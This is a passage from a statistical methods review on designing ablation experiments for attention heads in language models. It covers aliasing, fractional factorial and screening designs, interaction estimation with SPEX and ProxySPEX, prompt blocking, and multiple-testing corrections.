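Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports mixed results with the same idea in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first round zeroed 32 heads per mask, about 3 to 4 percent of a model's heads, and the second zeroed only 8 to reduce the side effects of broad damage. The regressions identified the dominant head for arithmetic in one model and for digit questions in another, but missed some members of the five-head sets that direct ablation had identified. For each of these sets, Quirke measured the effect of ablating all 31 nonempty subsets, which gives the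 interactions among the five heads directly.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits an additive model to rank 1,152 heads, using 200 masks that each ablate about 5 percent of them. It calls the model "a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that attention heads act independently". This is reasonable as long as the coefficients are not summed to predict the effect of a joint ablation.

Two other studies measured joint effects directly. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) zeroed a head and an MLP together in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the joint effect differed appreciably from the sum of the two single effects, but it covered only three cases. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why models flatter their users, compared joint and summed effects for pairs and groups of heads, and described three of the heads as backups for each other.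 But it measured damage by the divergence between two sets of predictions, a scale that can itself create interactions.

### Adding interactions to the fit

The regression can rarely include every interaction. The ResNet-50's filters form 258 million pairs, and even 96 attention heads form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. Methods that go beyond main effects therefore assume that only a few interactions are large, and search for those without testing every group of components.

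SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds the large Fourier coefficients using specially designed masks. Each set of masks yields sums of many coefficients, a mixing that statisticians call aliasing. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To identify which group of components that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some components switched to their opposite state in every mask. Switching component A reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains A and leaves the others unchanged, so the sign changes show which components are in the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, which lets SPEX identify the group even if noise makes a few signs wrong.

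Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the inputs of language models, not on their components. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 input features and interactions among up to five of them. Butler and colleagues' successor, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate predictions. It draws masks completely at random and fits boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. It then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, usually about 200.

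The conversion is exact and easy to follow in a small case. Suppose a tree for the three-head example first checks head A. If A is intact, it predicts 2.925. If A is ablated, it also checks B, and predicts 2.65 with B intact and 0.9 with B ablated. At each split, we take the average of the two branches and half of their difference. This gives

2.35 − 0.575x<sub>A</sub> − 0.4375x<sub>B</sub> − 0.4375x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>,

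with ablated coded as +1 and intact as −1. The first two numbers match the full ANOVA, and the last two are close to its −0.475 and −0.4. The tree found the interaction by checking B only after A, without a list of all the pairs. But this structure also produced a term for B alone, of the same size as the interaction.

Trees therefore suit functions in which large interactions come with large lower-order terms. Butler and colleagues tested whether language models have this structure. For each group of features with one of the largest coefficients, they measured what share of the groups with one fewer feature also had one of the largest coefficients. The share averaged over 80 percent. They had fitted the coefficients with SPEX, so the result didn't come from the trees' bias toward this structure.

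Including single features inflates the figure. The only group with one member fewer than a single feature is the empty group, whose coefficient is the mean. The mean is usually among the largest coefficients, so single features typically score 100 percent. In an example from Butler and colleagues, the four largest terms are the mean, two single features and one pair. The rate is 7/8, although only one of the pair's two members is among the top terms.

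This evidence also comes from words and image patches, not attention heads. Some interactions between heads should follow the same pattern, because when two heads can replace each other, or when each needs the other, their main effects are as large as their interaction if all masks are equally likely. But if ablating one head reverses the direction of the other's effect, the pair can have an interaction with no main effects. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did worse when large interactions lacked lower-order terms, so ProxySPEX could miss such pairs.

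### Pruning heads in Llama

In their study of Llama's attention heads, Butler and colleagues divided the 231 questions on US history into 120 for fitting and 111 for testing. For each group of three layers, they measured accuracy on the 120 questions under 5,000 random masks, each of which zeroed about half of the group's 96 heads. Measuring one group took about two and a half hours on a single processor.

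They then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. For comparison, they did the same with LASSO, which has no interactions, and also took the best of 5,000 random masks at each level. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy at all three levels in all three groups. This is evidence that interactions help predict which heads the model can do without, but each test question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so small leads are weak evidence.

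After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half of the layer's heads remained. This rescaling could contribute to the interactions within layers, which grew with depth.

Such scaling creates interactions between heads in the same layer. Suppose a layer has three heads that add 3, 0 and 0 to the output. Removing one of the heads that add 0 raises the output from 3 to 4.5, and removing both raises it to 9. The second difference is 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 3 = 3, although neither head contributes anything. The effect would be smaller with 32 heads, and since the scaling applies to every layer, it can't by itself explain an increase with depth. But some of the interactions within layers, and some of ProxySPEX's advantage over LASSO, may come from the scaling and not from how the model works. Repeating the runs without the scaling would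 show whether they do.

The compressed sensing study also used ProxySPEX to find heads for school maths, with 500 runs on layers 14–16. Ablating the five heads it selected lowered the score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for the study's own additive method, which used 300 runs on the whole model. This is a weak test of whether interactions matter, because the two heads behind most of the maths effect are in those three layers and any method that finds them will do well.

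### Near-intact and half-ablated models

COAR and ProxySPEX estimate effects with different fractions of the network ablated. Each COAR run leaves 90 or 95 percent of the components intact, shares that Shah and colleagues chose so that the ablated model's outputs would still resemble the original's. Each ProxySPEX run ablates about half of the heads under test. Nearly all of the 5,000 masks for a group would zero between 33 and 63 of its 96 heads, so the fit has no data close to the intact model.

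Zeroing 48 heads removes 4.7 percent of Llama's 1,024 heads, about the same share as in the ResNet-50 runs, but these 48 are all in three adjacent layers, and the damage depends on where the heads are. According to the compressed sensing study, zeroing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowers average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 38 points, and zeroing another in the same layer lowers it by 26. About three quarters of ProxySPEX's masks for layers 1–3 would remove at least one of these two heads. The early-layer and late-layer runs therefore also differ greatly in how much they damage the model.

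Coefficients estimated with sparse masks and half-ablated masks are therefore not interchangeable, and an additive fit can't convert between them because it omits the higher-order interactions. The choice of mask, like the choice of reference state, depends on the purpose, with sparse masks suited to studying the intact model and half-ablated masks to heavy pruning.

Finding backup heads calls for comparing each head's effect before and after the main heads are ablated. Gong and colleagues scored heads in several ways and calculated how often a true backup scored higher than another head, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best score from the intact model gave 67 percent. Measuring each head's effect after ablating the main heads gave 76 percent, and comparing that effect with the same head's effect in the intact model gave 94 percent. The test covers one model and one set of known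 backups, but the comparison that did best measures an interaction, which a single set of main effects can't provide.

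## How can a study avoid running every combination?

A full table for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit has 67,108,864 masks, so running 100 prompts per mask would take 6.7 billion forward passes. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and far more triples. One way to reduce the number of runs is to draw masks at random and fit a simple model. An older method from statistics is to choose the masks so that each effect is mixed up only with effects that are probably negligible.

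### Half of the three-head table

Suppose we can do only four of the eight runs in the running example. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the standard construction. We write out a full table for heads A and B, then set head C by multiplying their columns. If we code ablated as +1 and intact as −1, the rule is x<sub>C</sub> = x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>, so we ablate C whenever A and B are in the same state. Statisticians call this rule the generator.

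| Ablated heads | x<sub>A</sub> | x<sub>B</sub> | x<sub>C</sub> | x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub> | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2.0 |
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3.5 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3.8 |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |

The columns for A and for the BC interaction are identical, so the two effects are aliased, meaning these runs can't distinguish them. The average output is 2.15 with A ablated and 2.90 with A intact, which gives an estimate of −0.75. This is the sum of A's main effect, −1.15, and the BC effect of +0.40 on the textbook scale.

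To find all the aliases, we multiply both sides of the generator by x<sub>C</sub>. Since x<sub>C</sub> times itself is always 1, the product x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>x<sub>C</sub> is 1 in every run. Statisticians write this defining relation as I = ABC. Multiplying any effect by ABC and cancelling repeated letters gives its alias, so A is aliased with BC, B with AC, and C with AB.

The other four masks make up the complementary half, with I = −ABC, and there the aliases enter with the opposite sign.

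| Head | Main effect, all eight runs | Estimate from A, B, C, ABC | Estimate from none, AB, AC, BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.15 | −0.75 | −1.55 |
| B | −0.95 | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| C | −1.45 | −2.25 | −0.65 |

C looks three times as important as A in one half and less than half as important in the other. A study that ran only one half could not detect the problem, because a constant and three effects fit four outputs exactly.

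A foldover adds a second set of runs that reverses every level in the original design. The average of A's two estimates is its main effect, −1.15, and half their difference is the BC effect, +0.40. With three heads, the foldover completes the full table, so it saves no runs. With seven components, the original design takes 8 runs and the foldover brings the total to 16, compared with 128 for the full table. Those 16 runs separate all seven main effects from all pair interactions.

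### Resolution

A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays constant across its runs. For the half fraction above, that product is ABC, so the resolution is three, written III by convention. In a resolution III design, at least one main effect is aliased with a pair interaction. In a resolution IV design, no main effect is aliased with a pair interaction, but some pair interactions are aliased with each other. In a resolution V design, main effects and pair interactions are not aliased with one another, and pair interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more components.

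| Design for 26 heads | Runs | Aliases of a main effect | Aliases of a pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution III | 32 | pairs and larger groups | main effects, pairs and larger groups |
| Resolution IV | 64 | triples and larger groups | other pairs and larger groups |
| Resolution V | 1,024 | groups of four or more | triples and larger groups |
| Full table | 67,108,864 | none | none |

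In the 64-run design, each estimate combines 1,048,576 effects, some added and some subtracted. The estimate is useful only if nearly all of those effects are close to zero. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the art of these designs as aliasing probably important effects with probably negligible ones. It also notes that a resolution IV design can identify main effects even though it can't identify a model with all the pairwise interactions. After the 26 main effects and the mean, the 64 runs leave at most 37 estimates for 325 pairs, or nearly nine pairs per estimate.

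*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) says that resolution V designs usually take too many runs for screening, where the aim is to find the few factors that matter. In a network, ablating the 26 heads singly and in pairs takes 352 masks and, on fixed prompts, gives every pair's Möbius dividend exactly. The resolution V design takes 1,024 runs and gives averaged interactions that still contain higher-order terms. For all 144 heads, the direct approach takes 10,441 masks, while a resolution V design of this kind needs at least 16,384. The fractional design is better for estimating averages over many damaged states, or when the runs are noisy.

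### Four parts of a coding agent

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used a resolution IV half fraction to study four optional parts of an agent that writes input files for simulators. The parts are document retrieval (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files (S), a validator the agent can call while it works (X), and a memory sheet in its instructions (M). The generator makes the product of all four columns constant, so the eight combinations are those with an even number of parts (none, any two, or all four).

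On 17 validation tasks, the main effects on a quality score between 0 and 1 were −0.037 for R, +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. The design separates these from pair interactions, but it gives only three estimates for the six pairs, each the sum of two interactions. From the published averages we can calculate −0.010 for RS plus XM, +0.007 for RX plus SM, and +0.002 for RM plus SX. The first two sums are about as large as the effects of X, M and S. The small third sum doesn't rule out interactions, since RM and SX could both be large with opposite signs.

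The spread between the three repetitions of each combination implies a standard error of about 0.009 for every effect. Only the harm from retrieval is clearly distinguishable from noise. The main effects predict that S, X and M together would score 0.923, the highest of the eight missing combinations. The study then ran that combination and measured 0.911, a difference that run-to-run variation could explain.

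The design worked better in a second test, on 30 tasks with fluid-dynamics software. There the effect of S was +0.168, and the other main effects and all three pair sums were within 0.017 of zero. The estimate for S also contains the three-way interaction of R, X and M, but that interaction is unlikely to be so large when everything else is so small.

The study's main claim is that the adapter makes the agent more reliable on harder tasks, but it tested only three of the eight combinations on those tasks. The score was 0.720 with none of the parts, 0.768 with X and M, and 0.781 with S and X. Both higher-scoring combinations include X, so X could account for most of the gain, or M and S could each contribute. The fraction loses its advantages when most of its runs are missing. X and S also perform the same check at different moments, which the study acknowledges partly mixes up their effects.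 More runs wouldn't fix this, because the overlap comes from how the parts are defined.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a similar difficulty with systems that retrieve documents for a language model. It used a computer search to choose 242 configurations that should give precise estimates, but ran only 167 of them. Those 167 were enough to estimate the main effects and 28 pair interactions, although one factor lost one of its four levels.

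### One run per component

Screening designs need even fewer runs because they estimate only main effects. The best known are Plackett-Burman designs. Box's *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments* explains that the number of runs in these designs is always a multiple of four. A design with n runs can estimate up to n − 1 main effects, so 148 runs are enough for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small if interactions are negligible.

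If they aren't, the interactions bias the estimates of the main effects. *MOODE* (2024), which describes software for designing experiments, shows that in the 12-run design, every pair interaction biases the main effect of every factor outside the pair by plus or minus one third of the interaction's size. With 11 factors, each interaction biases nine main effects, and the squares of the nine coefficients add up to 1. The squares also add up to 1 in the 148-run design, where a typical coefficient is about 0.083 (one divided by the square root of 145).

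A single interaction therefore adds little error to any one estimate. The design can cope with a few strong interactions, but not with weak ones throughout the network. If 50 pairs interact with similar strength and random signs, a head's estimate is typically off by about 0.6 times the size of one interaction. If all 10,153 pairs that exclude the head interact in this way, the error is more than eight times the size of one interaction.

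Ablating the heads one at a time takes 145 runs, almost the same number as the Plackett-Burman design. On fixed prompts, a network has no independent error from run to run, so ablating single heads measures each head's effect in the intact model exactly. Using the same prompts in every run also removes much of the variation between prompts. The Plackett-Burman design therefore makes sense only for a researcher who wants effects averaged over heavily ablated models. It would be much more precise in agriculture or industry, where runs do have independent errors. If each error has size σ, the design estimates an effect with an error of 0.16σ, compared with 1.4σ for the difference between two single runs.

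Partial aliasing can also help a study detect interactions without additional runs. In a Plackett-Burman design, each interaction biases many main effects, and the pattern of these biases can reveal the interaction if few effects are large. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) reports that statisticians have nevertheless taken it for granted since the 1940s that only additional runs can separate aliased effects. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) describes a strategy that Hamada and Wu proposed in 1992. They first look for factors with large main effects, then consider only interactions that involve at least one of those factors, and refit the model.

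The review illustrates this with a 12-run experiment on how long repaired metal castings last. The polishing method alone explains 45 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the lifetime. Adding the interaction between polishing and the final surface treatment raises this to 89 percent. The surface treatment's main effect is only a fifth as large as polishing's, so ranking the factors by main effect would have missed its importance.

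Supersaturated designs have fewer runs than effects to estimate. In 1993, Dennis Lin showed that half of a Plackett-Burman design can serve as one. We pick a column, keep the runs where it is +1, and assign factors to the remaining columns. Half of the 28-run design can test 26 factors in 14 runs, enough for the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Main effects are partly aliased with each other as well as with interactions, so the method works only if few heads matter. The compressed sensing study of Llama's heads relied on the same assumption.

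### Testing components in groups

A study can also save runs by ablating whole groups first and then examining only the groups that matter. Robert Dorfman proposed the idea in 1943 for blood tests on army recruits. Testers would pool several samples and test individuals only if the pool was positive. If 144 heads are split into 12 groups of 12 and only one head is important, 12 group tests and 12 individual tests would find it. If five important heads are in five different groups, the total is 72 tests.

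Sequential bifurcation splits the groups repeatedly. In the version that Bert Bettonvil and Jack Kleijnen developed for simulation models, we put the components in order, and each run ablates every component up to some point in the list. The difference in results between two runs is the effect of the group between their stopping points. If the effect is large, we split the group by adding a run that stops in the middle of it. Finding a single important head among 144 takes about ten runs.

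The method assumes that effects add and that all have the same known direction. In the running example the effects do not add, so the result depends on the order of the components. Ablating A, B and C cumulatively in that order lowers the output from 4.0 to 3.5, 1.0 and then 0.8, so the method attributes a drop of 0.5 to A, 2.5 to B and 0.2 to C. It would probably discard C, which halves the logit difference when ablated alone. In the order C, B, A, the drops are 2.0 for C, 0.1 for B and 1.1 for A, and it would discard B instead.

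Opposite signs cause a different problem, because two strong heads in one group can cancel. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, noising an S-inhibition head lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 1.21, and noising one of the negative name movers raises it by 1.25. If these effects added, a group containing only these two heads would appear to have almost no effect. The group test detects them because they interact, and noising both lowers the logit difference by about 0.6, but a study couldn't have relied on that interaction in advance.

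*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared three grouped searches for language models. The components were single MLP neurons, or the separate vectors that a head computes at each token position, both much smaller than whole heads. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations, too many to patch one at a time.

- *Blocks* assigns components to random groups, patches each group, and then tests the members individually, starting with the group that has the largest effect. They tried group sizes from 2 to 250.
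- *Hierarchical* puts groups inside larger groups and works downwards. If only one component matters and each group has b subgroups, the search takes about b × log<sub>b</sub>N runs for N components. This is smallest when b is about 2.7, so they used 3.
- *Subsampling* patches each component independently with probability p, and subtracts the average effect of the runs without a given component from the average of those with it.

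All three rely on effects being roughly additive. Blocks and Hierarchical rank each group by the absolute size of its net effect, so they can miss components whose effects cancel within a group. Subsampling avoids this because each component appears with different components in every run. Kramár and colleagues prove that, if components interact only in pairs, the Subsampling estimate of a component's effect differs from its effect in the intact model by p times the sum of its pair interactions. This difference, which they call a bias, is the difference between a main effect and a simple effect given by the conversion formula.

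They used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for p because larger values performed consistently worse. This is indirect evidence of interactions. In an additive network with one pair of prompts, p would not affect the sampling error, because a larger p makes the runs vary more but also patches each component in more runs, and the two effects cancel exactly. Variation between prompts could be another reason, since patching more components amplifies it. They also measured the output by the negative log probability of the correct token, a scale that can itself create interactions.

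A gradient method beat all three searches. Attribution patching approximates the effect of every single patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. For large components such as whole layers, where gradients may be poor approximations, Kramár and colleagues still suggest Blocks for a single pair of prompts and Subsampling for many. After selecting the top 1,024 components with an improved gradient method, they also used Subsampling to patch random subsets of the rest and put an upper limit on the largest effect they might have missed.

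Groups are more informative when their members do the same job. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 IOI heads into seven groups, so a full table needs only 128 masks. With half of these masks, the interaction between any two groups would still be aliased only with a five-way interaction. But a group's effect can hide differences between its members. The individual effects of the backup name movers, for example, differ even in sign. Researchers also have to know the groups first. In an unstudied model, they could group heads by layer, which gives 4,096 masks for GPT-2 small, but there is little reason to expect heads in one layer to have similar effects.

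### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

All these shortcuts depend on three regularities that experimenters have often observed:

- Effect sparsity means that only a few effects are large.
- Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than pair interactions, and pairs larger than triples.
- Heredity means that an interaction is more likely to be large if its members have large main effects. JMP (2026), a maker of statistics software, distinguishes a strong form, which requires every lower-order part of an interaction to be in the model, from a weak form, which requires only one chain of them.

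Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) checked these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 41 percent of main effects were active (large enough to stand out from the rest), compared with 11 percent of pair interactions and 7 percent of triples. A pair interaction was active about 33 percent of the time if both of its main effects were, 5 percent if only one was, and 0.5 percent if neither was.

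These regularities are strong, but they come from experiments on physical and engineering systems, in which the experimenters had mostly picked factors they expected to matter. Most of the active interactions were also synergistic, meaning that when both factors were set to raise the output, the interaction raised it further. Heads that depend on each other fit this pattern. Backup heads show the opposite pattern, because each adds less when the other is working.

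Backups also fit heredity poorly. The name movers as a group have a small effect when noised alone, and so does one of the backups that interact with them most. A search that starts from large single effects could therefore miss both. ProxySPEX reports a rate of over 80 percent for a similar property, but that rate is for model inputs, not heads.

Whether a network obeys hierarchy also depends on how many components each run ablates. The table shows the share of the variance that comes from main effects in two circuits. One is the earlier pair of heads that can replace each other. The other is an invented circuit of six heads that are all necessary, so the output is 4 if all are intact and 0 otherwise.

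| Circuit | Half of the heads ablated on average | 5 percent ablated on average |
|---|---|---|
| six heads, all necessary | 10% | 88% |
| two heads, either is enough | 67% | 10% |

When half of the heads are ablated on average, the six-head circuit works in only 1 of 64 masks. Ablating a head changes the output only if the other five are intact, so each main effect is −0.125, even though any single ablation of the intact circuit lowers the output by 4. All 63 main effects and interactions have coefficients of the same size, which violates sparsity and hierarchy. Ablating fewer heads restores hierarchy in this circuit but removes it in the circuit with backups, where single ablations do nothing and double ablations are rare, so no single mask density suits both circuits.

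### Balanced or sparse masks

The standard two-level designs are balanced, meaning each component is ablated in half of the runs. In the 148-run design for GPT-2 small, a typical run would ablate about 72 heads. Few of those models could still do the task, and we can learn little about how the intact model works by comparing broken ones. A balanced design is safer when it covers only a few components and leaves the rest of the network intact.

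Sparse masks keep the model closer to normal, but they make estimates less precise. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) treats the probability of each intervention as an adjustable dosage, and describes the random designs this produces as a flexible version of full and fractional factorials. If each run has an independent error of fixed size, lowering the dosage from half of the components to 5 percent requires about 5 times as many runs to estimate a main effect with the same precision, and about 28 times as many for a pair interaction. At 5 percent, a given pair would be ablated together only two or three times in 1,000 runs.

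A researcher who already suspects which heads have backups can find those backups with fewer runs. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, this means ablating each of the other 141 heads once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated, which takes 284 masks, including the two reference runs. This comparison directly measures each head's interaction with the name movers, without aliasing between heads, and keeps most of the network intact. It also identified backups best in tests by Gong and colleagues. Finding backups for heads that the researcher didn't think to ablate still requires a broader search.

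## How should the results be replicated and tested?

Agricultural experiments repeat every treatment because two plots of wheat with the same fertiliser give different yields. A network, however, gives the same output for the same prompt, mask and replacement values, apart from small rounding differences between machines or batch sizes, so a rerun checks the code but gives no new evidence about the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran three versions of a head-ablation study twice each, and each pair of saved results matched byte for byte except for the timestamp.

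New evidence has to come from something that could have been different:

- another prompt
- another donor, if the replacement activation comes from a randomly chosen prompt
- another model, for example one trained from a different random seed

The sample size for a claim is the number of independent draws from the population the claim covers. Running a thousand prompts through one model gives a sample of a thousand for a claim about prompts, but only one for a claim about models. Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, and again found five heads with a large effect, but in different positions. This result supports the procedure but does not support a claim about particular heads.

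*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a component's effect as a random variable that depends on the prompt and the donor. If the effect has variance v<sub>p</sub> between prompts and v<sub>d</sub> between donors, the average over n prompts with k donors each has variance v<sub>p</sub>/n + v<sub>d</sub>/(nk). Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding donors per prompt reduces only the second, so extra forward passes are usually better used on new prompts.

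### Prompts as blocks

Some prompts are much easier for the model than others. The prompt is what NIST's *Randomized block designs* calls a nuisance factor, one that affects the result but is not of primary interest. The remedy is to treat each prompt as a block and run every mask on it. The table shows four invented prompts for heads A and B of the running example, with C intact.

| Prompt | Neither ablated | A | B | A and B | Interaction |
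|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | −2.3 |

The last column is the second difference for each prompt. The four values have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error of their mean is 0.26/√4 = 0.13, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.7 to −1.9. If we treated the 16 outputs as unrelated runs, the standard error would be 1.5, and the interval would include zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the paired method. They compute each effect for each prompt pair and report the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √1,000.

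Counting masks as independent observations is a more dangerous mistake. Suppose a researcher runs 128 masks on one prompt, fits the main effects by regression and takes the standard errors from the fit. The residuals are interactions, not random error, and would be identical in a second run. The researcher therefore can't use the standard errors to infer what would happen on another prompt.

With only a few prompts, estimates of average effects can be imprecise even if each prompt is run under many masks. Suppose seven components do not interact, and the main effect of each varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Running ten prompts under all 128 masks produces 1,280 rows, and a regression that treats these rows as independent gives a standard error of about 0.04 for each average main effect. The correct standard error is 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, because the rows come from only ten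 prompts.

### Effects without a linear model

Textbooks often introduce factorial effects as coefficients in a linear model with random errors, which is an odd description of a network that has neither property. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define the effects without such a model. Each experimental unit, here a prompt, has a fixed row of 2<sup>K</sup> potential outcomes, one for each combination of K factors. The unit's main effects and interactions are the usual differences between the averages of two halves of this row, and the population effects are averages over units. (In their two-factor example, the printed signs for the interaction are 1, −1, 1, −1, which only reverse the second main effect. They should be 1, −1, −1, 1.)

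In the setting Dasgupta and colleagues study, as in a medical trial, each unit receives only one combination, so nobody can observe a unit's own effects. Their variance formula includes a term for how much these effects differ between units. This term can't be estimated from the data, and leaving it out generally makes the intervals too wide. In an ablation study, the researcher can run a prompt under every mask and see its whole row in the table above. The spread of the table's last column is the variation between units that Dasgupta and colleagues could not estimate.

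Whether a mean effect needs an uncertainty interval depends on which prompts the claim covers. If the claim is only about the 1,000 prompts of a particular benchmark and the study ran them all, the mean effect is exact and needs no interval. If the prompts are a sample of all the sentences that a generator could produce, the interval applies to the mean effect over that wider set, but not over other kinds of sentences.

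If a study uses 20 templates with 50 sentences each, and a fifth of the variance in an effect lies between templates, the 1,000 sentences provide only as much information about new templates as about 93 independent ones. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that different templates tend to activate different circuits, which suggests that the share of variance between templates could be substantial.

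Méloux and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result for paraphrases. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. This overlap averaged 0.80 for paraphrased prompts but only 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement. An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share 72 percent of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap averages at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

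### When the factorial design is more efficient

Suppose a study tests seven components in N runs, and each run has an independent error with variance s². A balanced factorial ablates each component in half of the runs. Each main effect is then the difference between two averages of N/2 runs, with variance 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N. A one-at-a-time study splits the runs equally among eight masks (the intact model and seven single ablations), so each effect has variance 8s²/N + 8s²/N = 16s²/N. The one-at-a-time study therefore needs four times as many runs for the same precision. Giving the intact model a larger share of the runs reduces the variance only to about 13s²/N.

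If every component had a separate experiment with its own control group, the variance would be 28s²/N. Medical researchers often compare factorial experiments with separate ones in this way. According to *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, a protocol for a trial of HIV support, a factorial experiment on five components needs 512 participants, whereas five separate experiments would need 2,560.

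These calculations assume that different masks run on different prompts. Pairing, which runs the masks on the same prompts, changes the comparison. The table assumes that outputs vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 under every mask, and that a component's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Every design uses 6,400 forward passes.

| Design for seven components | Prompts | Standard error of an effect |
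|---|---|---|
| One at a time, a new prompt for every run | 6,400 | 0.075 |
| Full factorial, a new prompt for every run | 6,400 | 0.038 |
| One at a time, the same prompts under all 8 masks | 800 | 0.018 |
| Full factorial, the same prompts under all 128 masks | 50 | 0.071 |

Pairing alone removes most of the noise, because a prompt's general difficulty cancels when we subtract. After that, precision depends on the number of prompts, and the full factorial leaves only 50. Researchers who run every mask on every prompt therefore can't justify the full factorial as an efficient way to estimate single effects. They need it to measure interactions or effects averaged over damaged states, which single ablations can't measure.

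### Effects that differ between prompts

A head's mean effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the magnitude of the mean. Head L10H6, a backup name mover, has a mean effect of +0.309 with an interval of ±0.040, which implies a standard deviation of 0.65. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, restoring this head worsens performance on nearly a third of the pairs.

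When a component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, the component and the prompt interact. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. A fast gradient approximation raised this ratio above one, so part of the instability in published circuits comes from the approximation.

Interactions between components can also vary from prompt to prompt, and values with opposite signs can cancel in the mean. A study should therefore report the standard deviation of each contrast across prompts and the share of prompts on which it has the same sign as the mean. If a contrast's values fall into two clusters, the researcher can look for a feature of the prompts that separates them, such as the order of the two names, and add it as a factor in the next experiment.

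### Thousands of tests

Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 515 false discoveries if no pair interacted. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000005. An interaction then has to be 4.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than a search for candidates requires. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/10,296. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. If 100 pairs pass, the threshold is about 0.0005, a hundred times the Bonferroni threshold. The standard guarantee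 holds when the tests are independent or positively related, but tests of pairs that share heads and prompts may be neither. A version that allows any dependence divides the threshold by 9.8.

Significance is also a weak criterion in a network, because hardly any pair will have an interaction of exactly zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs to measure interactions in 44 head pairs, each including an S-inhibition head. All 44 intervals excluded zero, even for a pair with an interaction of only −0.004, about a thousandth of the model's usual logit difference. Researchers need to decide beforehand how large an interaction must be to matter.

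Choosing among several scores or cutoffs also counts as running multiple tests. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), four heads that mattered under ablation all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a score for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013. The researchers then shuffled the scores 10,000 times and, for each shuffle, kept the best result across three scores and three cutoffs, as an analyst might have done. This raised the probability tenfold, to 0.013.

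### Separate prompts for selection and testing

The largest estimated effects in a search are partly due to luck. If none of the 10,296 pairs interacted and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02, the largest estimate would still be about 0.08 from zero. Testing that pair on the same prompts would count this chance error as evidence of an interaction, so the test needs new prompts.

Huang demonstrates this on a simple copying task. Each prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and GPT-2 small should continue with the fourth. Before measuring any head, Huang split 200 such prompts into two halves. On the first half, he zeroed each of the 144 heads and selected the five whose removal most reduced the log probability of the right word. On the second half, zeroing one of these five heads reduced that log probability by 0.412 on average.

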